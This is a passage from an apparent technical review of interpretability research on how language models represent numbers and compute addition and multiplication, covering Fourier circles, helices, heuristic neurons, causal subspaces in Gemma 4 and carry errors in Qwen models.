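A model can also learn these periods without training on ordinary text. When Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on sums of numbers with up to nine digits, probes for T = 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect with either training algorithm. When they used only sums whose numbers and answers were at most 999, the probes stayed near chance, and the peaks varied with the algorithm and the random starting weights.

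The difference comes from how the tokenizer splits numbers. A nine-digit number takes three tokens of three digits each, so the model has to produce each token of the answer as

cᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ + carry) mod 1000

For example, if the last groups of digits in two numbers being added are 700 and 600, the last token of the answer is 300 and the model must carry 1. The network uses the same vectors to read and produce tokens, so training pushes them towards an arrangement in which addition wraps around at 1,000. Circles whose periods divide 1,000, including 2, 5 and 10, wrap around this way. Sums up to 999 never wrap around, so training examples limited to those sums would look the same if the wrapping point were 1,111.

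A comparison of two tokenizers supports this explanation. On six-digit addition, a tokenizer that split numbers into three-digit groups led to readable remainders, but one that gave most six-digit numbers a single token did not. These experiments covered only the vectors for individual tokens, so they don't show how a full-sized language model uses the resulting circles to add.

The periods also depend on the number system. When sums were written in base 15, the remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 became readable. In base 16, no remainders did, and the peaks appeared at arbitrary frequencies. Fu and colleagues believe that the model benefits when it can split a calculation into smaller independent ones. The remainders for 2 and 5 together give the last digit in base 10, and those for 3 and 5 give the remainder after division by 15. Sixteen has no such split because it is a power of a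 single prime. This would explain the pattern, but they tested only three bases, and a natural next step would be to test another prime power, such as 9.

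## Two-digit addition in GPT-J, Pythia and Llama

A model that represents 17 and 8 as points on circles still has to combine them to get 25. Researchers first worked out how a network can do this by studying small transformers trained only on modular addition, where sums wrap around at a fixed number, like hours on a clock. They later found similar circles in general-purpose language models, but disagree about whether those models add by one procedure or by many narrow rules.

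### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs, which it memorised, and after about 10,000 passes through the data it began to answer the other pairs correctly too. The trained network placed each number on five circles. Every circle completes a whole number of turns in 113 steps, so sums wrap around in the right place. The circles' periods, such as 113/14 (about 8.1), are unrelated to decimal digits.

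On a circle, adding numbers means adding angles. With period 10, the number 17 is at 252 degrees and 8 is at 288 degrees. Together they make 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180, and 180 degrees is the point for 5, the last digit of 25. A network has coordinates rather than angles, however, so it needs the identities

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

The number 17 is at (−0.31, −0.95) and 8 is at (0.31, −0.95). The cosine of the sum of their angles is −0.10 − 0.90 = −1 and the sine is −0.29 + 0.29 = 0, which gives (−1, 0), the point for 5.

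A linear map cannot compute these products. The simplest example is the circle of period 2, where even numbers are at 1 and odd numbers at −1, so the product of two numbers' values is 1 if their sum is even and −1 if it is odd. A linear map can only add an amount that depends on one number to an amount that depends on the other. Its outputs for even + even and odd + odd would therefore have the same total as its outputs for even + odd and odd + even, but the correct totals are 2 and −2.

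Reading the answer from the circles needs no further products of inputs. The network gives each candidate answer c the score

score(c) = Σₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

where each wₖ is the angle of one step on one circle. For a fixed c, this is a linear function of the sum's coordinates. The five waves all peak together only at the right answer.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account in the MLP's neurons, which are the coordinates of its hidden vector σ(W₁h + b₁). Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a combination of sines and cosines at a single frequency. Removing any one of the five main frequencies from the output raised the network's loss substantially, while removing all the other frequencies lowered the loss by 70%.

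### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this procedure the Clock algorithm and described a rival, the Pizza algorithm, in networks that add modulo 59. The rival appeared when they fixed the attention weights, so that attention could only average the two input points. The average of the points for 17 and 8 is (0, −0.95), which lies at 270 degrees, half of 540. A network therefore only has to double the angle, which it can do approximately with absolute values:

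x = |cos α + cos β|/2 − |sin α + sin β|/2

A similar formula gives y. For 17 + 8, the result is (−0.95, 0), again in the direction of 5. ReLU neurons can compute absolute values, since |u| = ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u).

The method works badly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The averages of 17 and 2 and of 8 and 3 are both at the centre, although the sums end in 9 and 1. Networks compensate by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a Pizza network, it answered 33% of questions correctly, and with three circles it answered 91%. The output is also proportional to |cos((α − β)/2)|, so it weakens as the two inputs move apart. A formula with this factor explained 99% of the variance in that network's output for each circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

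The distinction may be smaller than it first appeared. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, examined groups of neurons with the same frequency, including those in networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of each algorithm. In both kinds of network, the neurons' inputs formed the same filled disc, the shape that results from adding the two points. They conclude that the pure Clock circuit is possible but does not arise naturally. Their typical neuron receives a plain sum of waves, which can be rewritten as a product:

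cos(α + φ) + cos(β + φ) = 2 cos((α − β)/2) cos((α + β)/2 + φ)

The input therefore already varies with half the angle of the sum, and the nonlinear function that follows can help double that angle. No component has to multiply the original coordinates explicitly. In work on language models, "Clock" more loosely means that the model turns circular codes for two numbers into a circular code for their sum.

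### Fourier features in pretrained models

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to pretrained models in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on sums of two numbers up to 260, until it got 99.7% of new problems right. They then converted what each attention and MLP block added to the residual stream into scores for the number tokens, and split those scores into waves. In the last 15 layers, the strongest short-period waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. (Over whole numbers, a wave of period 2.5 repeats every five.) For 15 + 93, one MLP raised the scores of all even numbers, while others raised the scores of numbers near 108.

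Zhou and colleagues filtered out these waves to test whether the model needed them. In the table, short waves have periods of about 10 or less.

| Waves removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.7% |
| Long waves, from attention | 99.1% |
| Long waves, from MLPs | 35.9% |
| Long waves, from both | 5.9% |
| Short waves, from attention | 78.4% |
| Short waves, from MLPs | 98.1% |
| Short waves, from both | 27.1% |

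The errors fit the description too. Without long waves in the MLPs, the model gave answers that were off by 10, 50 or 100 but had the right last digit. Without short waves in attention, it missed by less than 6.

The circles came from pretraining. The smaller GPT-2 reached 54% accuracy when trained from scratch on the same sums, but 100% in all five runs when given the pretrained model's number embeddings. Those embeddings also contain information about each number's size, so the comparison does not show how much the circles alone helped. Zhou and colleagues found the same periods in GPT-J and Phi-2 when those models were given four worked examples in the prompt and no further training. In GPT-J, 93% of the wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10.

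### A helix for each number

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, gave three models all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. At the first number's token, they fitted the residual stream with a helix:

hₐ ≈ C · (a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), …, cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100))

The helix code is a list of nine entries, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, that the matrix C places in the residual stream. Periods 2, 5 and 10 came from peaks in GPT-J's activations. The peak at 2 appeared when 360 numbers were analysed but not when 361 were, though later experiments showed that the model used period 2. Period 100 was chosen partly because people write numbers in base ten.

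A code can fit the activations well and still miss what the model uses, so they replaced the model's activations with the fitted versions. For example, one can run the model on 40 + 8, replace the activation at 40 with the helix's approximation of the activation for 17, and measure how much the score for 25 rises. The table gives the average rise in GPT-J at the best layer for each code. "Principal components" means the nine directions with the most variance, and the polynomial has powers of a up to the ninth.

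| Task | Real activation | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

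On addition problems, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the real activation, and most of that comes from the circles. The result also held for numbers left out of the fit, and it disappeared when Kantamneni and Tegmark shuffled the numbers before fitting. Removing the helix's directions from the activation did about as much damage as removing the whole activation. On division, multiplication and the equation, however, nine principal components did better than the helix, so GPT-J must represent something else about numbers. The alternative codes tested did not include circles with other periods, and later researchers have tested the helix more strictly.

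### From two helices to their sum

Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers:

1. The residual stream at each number's token contains that number's helix.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with a few heads, turn that helix into scores for the answer.

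Patching 20 of the 448 heads had 84% of the effect of patching them all. Of those 20, 11 mainly copied the input helices, five passed the finished sum to the output, and four did some of both. The MLPs mattered more than the heads. At some layers, a nine-part helix for a + b reproduced the effect of the last token's activation better than 27 principal components did.

Zhou and colleagues had attributed most of the computation of last digits to attention. Both the models and the measurements differ between the studies. Filtering a block's output cannot distinguish a head that computes a last digit from one that passes on a digit computed by earlier MLPs. Five of GPT-J's heads appear to do the latter.

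The helix makes a separate carrying step unnecessary. On the circle of period 100, 17 is at 61.2 degrees and 8 is at 28.8 degrees, which add up to 90 degrees, the point for 25. Noise could shift this reading to 24 or 26, but the circles with shorter periods rule those out. Adding along a line is much less accurate. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number codes that explained 99.7% of the variance in the numbers, yet adding positions along it gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums up to 100, compared with over 80% for GPT-J itself.

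The same code also explains GPT-J's typical mistakes. Suppose the model scores each two-digit candidate c by adding cos(2π(25 − c)/T) over the four periods, with equal weights. Then 25 scores 4 and the next highest candidates, 15 and 35, score 3.81, while 24 and 26 score only 1.12. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low in 46% of cases and 10 too high in 28%. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute these errors to the conversion of the helix into scores, which is also slightly biased towards small answers. Failed carrying does not explain the errors, because an error of −10 was no more likely when the last digits added up to more than ten.

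Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the multiplication at the centre of the Clock algorithm. They know which MLPs take in the helices for a and b and produce the helix for a + b, but not how they do it. The evidence is also weaker in Llama, the most accurate of the three models at addition, where the helix for a + b recovered less of the effect at the last token. They suspect that Llama's different MLP design allows it to use other methods.

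### Many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, gave a different account of GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and two Llama 3 models. They studied all four arithmetic operations and ranked neurons by how much the answer changed when they patched each one. In the second half of Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic performance.

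Many of these neurons seem to follow simple rules. One is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it would raise the score of the correct answer, 158, along with the scores of many wrong answers. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, when the result has a certain digit pattern or when both numbers are the same. No single neuron identifies the answer, but many neurons together raise the score of the right one. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

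The researchers assigned a neuron to a rule if the prompts that activated it most overlapped by at least 60% with the prompts that the rule covers. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation followed at least one rule. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the prompts it covered from 95% to 66% on average, and lowered accuracy less on other prompts. Switching off the neurons whose rules applied to a given prompt lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply.

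Prompts the model answered wrongly had, on average, more neurons whose rules applied than prompts it answered correctly, so its mistakes did not come from a lack of applicable rules. On the wrongly answered prompts, however, these neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer. In saved versions of Pythia from different stages of training, the rule neurons emerged gradually, and Nikankin and colleagues found no sign that these neurons had replaced an earlier method.

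### Can both accounts describe the same neurons?

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) treats the two accounts as opposed, one algorithmic and the other heuristic, while *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) cites both as evidence that language models add with several circles. The two accounts' predictions differ in emphasis. If the model builds a helix for the sum, inserting the code for 25 should make it answer 25 whatever the original numbers were. If it relies on separate rules, it doesn't need an intermediate code for the sum, and disabling a rule should mainly harm the problems that rule covers. The experiments support both predictions. They are compatible because a neuron can apply a rule to a sum that it reads from a circle.

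For example, let n be the sum, and let a neuron compute

ReLU(cos(2π(n − 5)/10) − 0.9)

The example neuron outputs 0.1 when n ends in 5 and zero otherwise. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled neurons' inputs, before the nonlinear function, and would have found a wave of period 10, whereas Nikankin and colleagues classified the outputs, after the function, and would have found the rule "the result ends in 5". When the function cuts off a wave with a long period in the same way, the output looks like a rule that the result falls within a range.

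Counts of the rules are consistent with this account, since rules about last digits and remainders repeat at regular intervals, as waves do. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) looked for neurons that Llama 3 8B uses for sums written as symbols, as code and as word problems. Among the neurons common to all three forms, 72% of the labels for symbolic addition were rules about digit patterns or remainders, and most of the rest were ranges.

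*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from Llama 3.1 8B. It identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer's MLP, that the model uses for sums and for adding to dates and times. Setting their outputs to zero reduced accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while keeping them and removing the layer's other neurons reduced it only to 86%. Each of the 28 neurons responds to the sum with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and its output vector lies mainly in the plane for the same period. Two of them track whether the sum is odd or even, and switching off those two moved probability towards neighbouring answers with the wrong parity. Individually, the neurons behave like rules, but the outputs of neurons with the same period add up to a vector at the correct angle for the sum.

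Feucht and colleagues also found a plausible source for the missing multiplication. In Llama's gated MLP, each neuron computes two linear readings of the residual stream, g · h and u · h, passes the first through a smooth function similar to ReLU, and multiplies the result by the second. If one reading varies as a wave in a and the other as a wave in b, their product resembles a term in the Clock identity. About 17 of the 28 neurons separated the two inputs this way in questions about dates and times. In ordinary sums, however, both readings in every neuron depended on both numbers, so the model's exact method for those sums remains unclear.

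These findings reconcile the accounts better for addition than for arithmetic in general. Nikankin and colleagues regard Fourier features as only part of the mechanism, and they found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were specific to that operation. The helix also worked poorly for GPT-J's multiplication and division, where separate rules may play a larger part. A single model could use both methods. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) makes the same point about exact calculation and heuristics in comparisons of quantities.

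## Stricter tests of number geometry, including Gemma 4

The helix that fits a model's activations for numbers might reflect another quantity that varies with the number, or a different curve might fit them better. In 2026, researchers tested both possibilities on the three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark had studied. Others studied newer models that write their answers one digit at a time, including Gemma 4, where circles are visible but explain little of the answer.

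### Four claims about one shape

Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, separate four claims that are easy to confuse:

- **Decodability:** a linear map can recover a concept from the activations.
- **Shape:** the activations for the concept's values form a particular curve.
- **Ownership:** the curve belongs to that concept and not to a related one.
- **Causal use:** the model's output depends on the curve.

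The paper's running example is 23 × 17 = 391. Long multiplication starts with the units, 3 × 7 = 21, and this partial product determines both the last digit of the answer, 1, and the carry, 2. A probe for the last digit could therefore succeed only because the model represents the 21.

Kumar and colleagues gave GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B two-digit additions and multiplications, and kept the problems that each model answered correctly. They recorded the residual stream at the final equals sign in five layers and studied 108 concepts, such as digits, carries and column sums. They ran each analysis three times: on unchanged activations, on activations with the output direction of the answer's token removed, and on activations scaled to the same length. They called each combination of model, task, layer, concept and version of the activations a cell, and tested all four claims on the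 same cells.

To test decodability, they average the activations of all problems whose answer ends in 0, then of those ending in 1, and so on. The problem 23 × 17 goes into the group for 1. They then look for directions along which the ten averages differ more than they do when the labels are shuffled. A cell passes if it has at least one such direction, and 89% of the 1,620 cells with unchanged activations passed. This test is easy to pass, and different concepts share much of the same space. Between 78% and 91% of pairs had directions closer together than chance would predict.

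To test shape, they fit six curves within the directions they found, and compare each with a smooth cubic curve that has no repeating part. A shape wins only if the activations are at least about 150 times as probable under it as under the cubic curve, with a penalty for needless flexibility. In all 338 comparisons with a clear winner, the winner was one of two shapes:

ribbon: (s, cos ωn, sin ωn, s cos ωn, s sin ωn)

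torus: (cos ω₁n, sin ω₁n, cos ω₂n, sin ω₂n)

Here s is the number n rescaled to between 0 and 1, and ω is 2π divided by the period. A ribbon is a helix whose radius changes steadily with the number, and a torus is a pair of Fourier features with different periods. For the last digit of products such as 391, the ribbon fitted best in GPT-J and Llama, and the torus fitted best in Pythia. These results are not evidence against the four-circle helix, because the only helix among the six candidates had one circle.

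### Who owns the shape?

For 46 of the 108 concepts, Kumar and colleagues listed in advance the related concepts that could produce the same geometry. For the last digit of 23 × 17 = 391, the list contains the two factors, their last digits, the partial product 21 and the carry 2. The test removes the directions of all the listed concepts from the activations and fits the shape again. If the shape's advantage over the cubic curve grows, the shape counts as the concept's own; otherwise it counts as inherited. Of the 1,330 cells that reached this test, 253 (19%) had a shape that counted as the concept's own.

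This rule is strict, because a shape counts as inherited if its lead over the cubic curve has shrunk, even if it still fits far better. For some concepts, the arithmetic also determines the result in advance. The only products of two digits that end in 1 are 1, 21 and 81, so the average activation for a last digit of 1 is a weighted average of the activations for those three products. The directions for the last digit therefore lie within those for the partial product, and removing the partial product removes them too. The last digit inherited its shape in all 30 of its cells. None of the 217 shapes for answer digits and carries counted as their own, and the same reasoning applies to many of them.

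The 19% depends on which related concepts are on the lists. Removing a listed concept may also delete directions that belong to the concept under test, which would make an owned shape look inherited. If the true source of a shape is missing from the list, an inherited shape will look owned.

### Does the output depend on it?

To test whether the models use the shape, Kumar and colleagues replaced the part of an activation that lies in the shape's directions with its average over all problems. For 23 × 17 = 391, this erases whatever distinguishes a final 1 from the other digits. The shape has at most five directions, while the full set found by the probe has a median of nine. Erasing the full set lowered accuracy by an average of 12.6 percentage points. Erasing only the shape's directions lowered it by 7.7 points, or 61% as much. This share ranged from 32% for addition in Llama to 70% for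 addition in GPT-J.

A cell counts as causally active if erasing the shape's directions changes the correct answer's score by at least 0.5 more than erasing random directions does. About 41% of owned shapes and 42% of inherited ones met this standard, so owning a shape does not indicate whether the model uses it. Only 46 of the 1,330 cells passed all four tests. These cells cover 26 distinct combinations of model, task, layer and concept, because some combinations passed in more than one version of the activations.

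The causal test cannot show that the curve itself matters, because it erases a set of directions without moving the activation along the curve. A model that read each digit from those directions with a separate cut-off would also fail if they were erased. Random directions are also a weak control, and the five strongest of the probe's directions might have kept just as much of the effect.

One of the 46 successful cells shows how much the results depend on the lists. It concerns the column sum, the sum of the two tens digits (2 + 1 = 3 for 23 + 17), in GPT-J at layer 20. Removing the directions for the two tens digits eliminated 70% of the variance, but the ribbon's advantage nearly doubled. Erasing the ribbon's directions lowered accuracy by 35.5 points. Kumar and colleagues conclude that GPT-J has a code for the column sum beyond its codes for the two digits. But the list contained only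 those digits, not the full sum (40 in this example), which is closely related to the column sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark report that GPT-J builds its code for the full sum in layers 14 to 18, so the ribbon at layer 20 may well represent the full sum.

### The same number from text and from an image

A different approach is to find the directions that control the answer first, then study their geometry. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) does this with Gemma 4 12B, a Google model that accepts both text and images. The model can get 52 from the text "17 + 35" or from a picture of "91 − 39", and the paper investigates whether it represents 52 the same way in both cases.

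They used distributed alignment search to train a separate causal subspace for each of four conditions: addition and subtraction, each in text and in images. All answers were between 0 and 99, and they made the swaps in layer 43 of 48, at the last position before the answer. They tried subspaces with 16, 22 and 32 dimensions, and chose 22 because it was the smallest size that kept at least 90% of the 32-dimensional subspace's effect in every condition. Swapping those 22 coordinates, out of 3,840, made the model write the complete intended answer in 69% to 86% of cases.

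They then used the subspace from one condition in a second condition, scoring the result on a scale where 0% is the effect of a random subspace and 100% is the effect of the second condition's own subspace. Reusing subspaces directly between text and images, with the operation unchanged, recovered 53.2%, so the two conditions share some directions but not all.

To see whether the geometry was the same despite the different directions, they compared changes in the coordinates. Suppose the answer changes from 52 to 71, which moves the text coordinates by Δz_text and the image coordinates by Δz_image. They looked for a rotation Q and a single scale factor α that would make

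Δz_image ≈ α Q Δz_text

for all such changes. A rotation preserves the distances and angles between numbers (Q could also include a reflection, which preserves them too). They fitted the map on some problems and tested it on others.

| How the subspace is carried over | Effect recovered |
|---|---|
| Direct reuse of the same directions | 53.2% |
| Fitted rotation | 71.8% |
| Fitted rotation and scale | 91.4% |
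| Fitted scale without rotation | 0.6% |
| Any linear map | 96.3% |

Scaling alone fails because each subspace has its own arbitrary axes, so the first coordinate in one does not correspond to the first in the other. An unrestricted linear map, which could stretch some directions more than others, did only slightly better than the rotation and scale. This is good evidence that numbers from text and images have nearly the same arrangement. The scale factor from text to images was about 0.65, so the same change in the answer moves the representation less when the problem comes from an image.

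The maps can also be chained. For example, one map goes from text addition to image addition, and a second, fitted separately, goes from image addition to image subtraction. Such chains recovered 79.9% of the effect on average, compared with 80.7% for maps fitted directly between the two end conditions.

### Nine directions for the current digit and thirteen for the number

The shared geometry could have a trivial explanation. Gemma 4 writes one digit at a time, so at the last position before the answer it only has to produce the first digit, such as the 5 in 52. Text and image problems with the same answer would then have similar representations because they lead to the same next token.

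To check this, Juan and colleagues split the 22 directions of each causal subspace into two groups. Nine can affect the choice between digits, because the differences between the output vectors that score the ten digits span nine dimensions. The other 13 are perpendicular to all those differences, so changing an activation along them has no direct effect on which digit the model writes next.

The nine digit-output directions are essential for the current digit. When the team removed them from the causal subspace, swaps produced the intended answer less than 1% of the time, compared with 34% to 79% when the team removed nine random dimensions instead. Swapping only the other 13 directions gave the intended answer in 3% to 6% of cases. But those 13 directions still contain information about the whole number, beyond its last digit. After aligning two conditions, the researchers could use these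 directions to pick the correct value out of 20 that they had left out of the alignment in 75.5% of cases. Knowing only the last digit would give a little under half, and random sets of 13 directions, also perpendicular to the digit outputs, reached 38.3%.

The researchers used a mixed edit to find out what the directions do. They ran the model on 17 + 14 = 31, then inserted the nine directions from a problem whose answer was 52 and the 13 directions from a problem whose answer was 57. The model wrote 57 in 69.2% of cases and 52 in 3.7%. The probability of the first digit, 5, barely changed. In a follow-up, the researchers supplied the shared first digit, and the model's top choice for the next digit matched the source answer for the 13 directions in 77.6% of cases. When the two source answers were 52 and 67, the model often combined them, writing 57 in 51.6% of cases.

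Gemma 4 has therefore computed the second digit before it writes the first. This makes sense because the 5 in 17 + 35 = 52 depends on the carry from 7 + 5. At the next position, attention retrieves the stored information, and between layers 44 and 45 the effect of the edit turns towards the directions that select a digit. The 13 directions may not be specific to arithmetic, because the model's activations have much the same arrangement in them when the prompt only asks it to repeat the number 43.

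Juan and colleagues repeated the main experiments with Mistral's Ministral 3 14B. Control was weaker, and even with 32 directions, swaps produced the complete intended answer in only 30% to 40% of cases. Of those directions, the 23 that were perpendicular to the digit outputs identified left-out values 93% of the time, compared with 72% for random sets of the same size. In the mixed edit, the next digit matched the number inserted through the 23 directions in 39% of cases, up from 5% without the mismatch. The pattern is the same as in Gemma 4, but much of what determines Ministral's answer lies outside the subspace.

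### Visible circles that explain little

Gemma 4 also has the circles that researchers found in earlier models. In a plane chosen for period 10, a ring ordered by the answer's last digit starts to form at layer 35 and is clear by layer 38. To test how much these circles matter, Juan and colleagues ranked the directions in the causal subspace by how closely they aligned with the Fourier planes, then swapped only the most aligned ones. They did the same in Llama 3.1 8B, using a 16-dimensional causal subspace.

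| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Effect recovered by the 11 most Fourier-aligned directions | 84% | 23% |
| Size of the full causal subspace | 16 | 22 |
| Average squared cosine between those 11 and the Fourier planes | 13.1% | 2.6% |
| Intended answer ranked first after steering in the Fourier planes | 52% | About 5% |

In Gemma 4, the other 11 directions recovered only about 7% by themselves. Neither set of directions recovers much without the other, so the model's answer depends on a combination of directions that the Fourier planes mostly don't capture. Juan and colleagues call the Fourier geometry a signature and not a causal basis.

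The gap between the models is large, but the comparison is not entirely even, because 11 directions make up more than two thirds of Llama's subspace and only half of Gemma's. Even Llama's 11 directions lie mostly outside the Fourier planes, as the low squared cosine shows, so the 84% does not measure the effect of the circles alone. Llama also produces a two-digit answer as one token, while Gemma 4 has to produce one digit and retain the other for later, which could account for part of the gap. Isolating this effect would require models that differ only in how they split numbers. The steering results are the clearest evidence that Gemma 4's visible circles do not control its answers in the way that Llama's partly do.

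A model may also leave a curve unused because the task does not require it. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) examines how one of Alibaba's Qwen models determines which of two numbers is larger. The model represents the numbers on a curved manifold but compares them along a single straight direction.

### Carrying in longer sums

A model can add two-digit numbers without an explicit carry if the answer is a single token. But when it writes a ten-digit sum from left to right, it has to account for carries, because each digit depends on columns further right that it has not yet written. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Qwen3 4B, which treats every digit as a token. On sums of three ten-digit numbers, the model got 86% of individual digits right but only 28% of complete answers. At the fifth digit, 93% of its errors were off by exactly one,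 as if it had carried one too many or one too few.

They explain these errors with a continuous quantity called the carry potential. For the digit at position p, counting from the left, it is

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

where r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. Take 123 + 392 + 136 = 651. The tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so the carry potential for the hundreds digit is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives the true carry, 1, and the hundreds digit is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6.

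In their account, the model estimates Φ with some random noise and then rounds down. If the noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, then

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. The first term covers missed carries and the second covers extra ones. The best fit for Qwen3 4B was σ ≈ 0.05. At Φ = 1.51, an error is then practically impossible. In 123 + 392 + 183 = 698, however, Φ is 1.98 for the hundreds digit, and the chance of rounding to 2 and writing 7 instead of 6 is about 34%.

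### Evidence for the carry signal

As predicted, error rates are high when Φ is close to a whole number and low in between, and the formula accounts for 80% of the variation. Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B show the same pattern, with the formula accounting for about 70%. The first and last digits of the answer deviate from this pattern.

Wen and colleagues also describe a geometry that fits this account. In the last layer, the activations form ten clusters, one for each digit the model is about to write. Each cluster contains three strands, for incoming carries of 0, 1 and 2. Activations with the same column sum form a path across neighbouring clusters, ordered by Φ. For example, a column sum ending in 1 leads to the digit 1 with no carry, 2 with a carry of 1, and 3 with a carry of 2. Activations that lead to wrong answers lie mainly in the gaps between clusters.

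They found these paths with UMAP, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions and can distort distances, so they also checked distances in the original 2,560 dimensions. The ordering by Φ remained. The clusters run in a row from 0 to 9 with the ends far apart, whereas a circle of period 10 would put 0 next to 9. This doesn't rule out circles in earlier layers, because by the last layer the model has largely converted its result into a choice of token.

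The causal evidence is weak. The researchers shifted activations from the average for "digit 4, carry 1" towards the average for "digit 5, carry 2", and the model's output switched from 4 to 5. Cases near the boundary needed a smaller shift. But the two averages also differ in the digit the model is about to write, so at the last layer this shift would favour 5 even if the model had no carry signal.

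A better test combined two probes, one for the column sum and one for Φ. When the model's digit was inconsistent with both, the researchers replaced it with the digit that the probes implied, which raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%. A probe trained only to predict the correct digit reached 89.1%, so the gain is little evidence for the two-part structure. A more informative test replaced one probe's estimate with the true value. The true carry and the column-sum probe gave 96.0% correct digits, while the true column sum and a carry probe gave 90.5%, so the model evidently represents column sums more reliably than carries.

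A model might instead use only one column ahead, which would produce similar errors without random noise. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work that found such a narrow window. In 123 + 392 + 183, the tens column adds up to 19, and a model that ignored the units column could not determine whether a carry would bring it to 20. Errors would again cluster around whole numbers. For sums of three random numbers, the ignored columns contribute to Φ with a standard deviation of almost exactly 0.05, which matches the size of the noise surprisingly well. With four and five numbers, the fitted σ rose to 0.12 and 0.25, but the ignored columns would contribute only about 0.06. A short window could therefore explain the results for three numbers but not the rapid increase after that.

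### Multiplication errors

Multiplication is harder to explain in these terms. Juan and colleagues found that in Gemma 4, the approximate size of a product becomes readable before its exact value, and the directions controlling the answer change from layer to layer. They therefore left multiplication out of their main comparison.

In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested the carry-noise formula on Qwen3.5 2B using all 8,100 products of two two-digit numbers. For 23 × 17, the tens column sums to 2 × 7 + 3 × 1 = 17 and the units column to 21, so the carry potential for the hundreds digit is 1.91. The formula would predict a raised risk of error in that digit, but across all the products it fit the errors worse than a constant error rate, with an R² of −1.74.

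The errors had a different pattern. On a larger set with numbers of up to four digits, 92.7% of the wrong tens digits had the same parity as the correct digit, compared with 44% for random guesses. For example, a wrong answer to 23 × 17, which is 391, would more likely be 371 than 381. This suggests that the model retains a code of period 2 when it loses the exact digit, but Bolton and colleagues examined only the answers, not the activations. The effect was weaker in two other small Qwen models and absent in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B, which got fewer than a third of the problems right. In the two highest columns of Qwen3.5 2B's longest answers, 64% and 85% of the errors were off by one, as in addition.

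## The circle of weekdays and months

Models learn decimal circles for numbers partly because people write numbers in base ten, whereas weekdays and months are cyclic however they are written. Engels and colleagues found both arranged on circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and showed that moving a point on the circle changes a model's answers. Later work has proposed explanations for why these circles form, but researchers disagree about whether the points between Monday and Tuesday on the circle represent anything.

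### Measuring whether a feature splits into parts

A feature is irreducible if it cannot be split into two parts that are independent or never active together. Real activations never meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two indices to measure how close a feature comes to each condition.

The separability index covers independence:

S(f) = min I(a; b)

I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing a reveals about b and is zero if they are independent. The minimum is over all rotations of the plane. A round, normally distributed cloud scores zero. A ring scores higher because its two coordinates depend on each other at every angle.

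The mixture index covers parts that never occur together:

M(f) = max P(|v · f + c| < ε · s)

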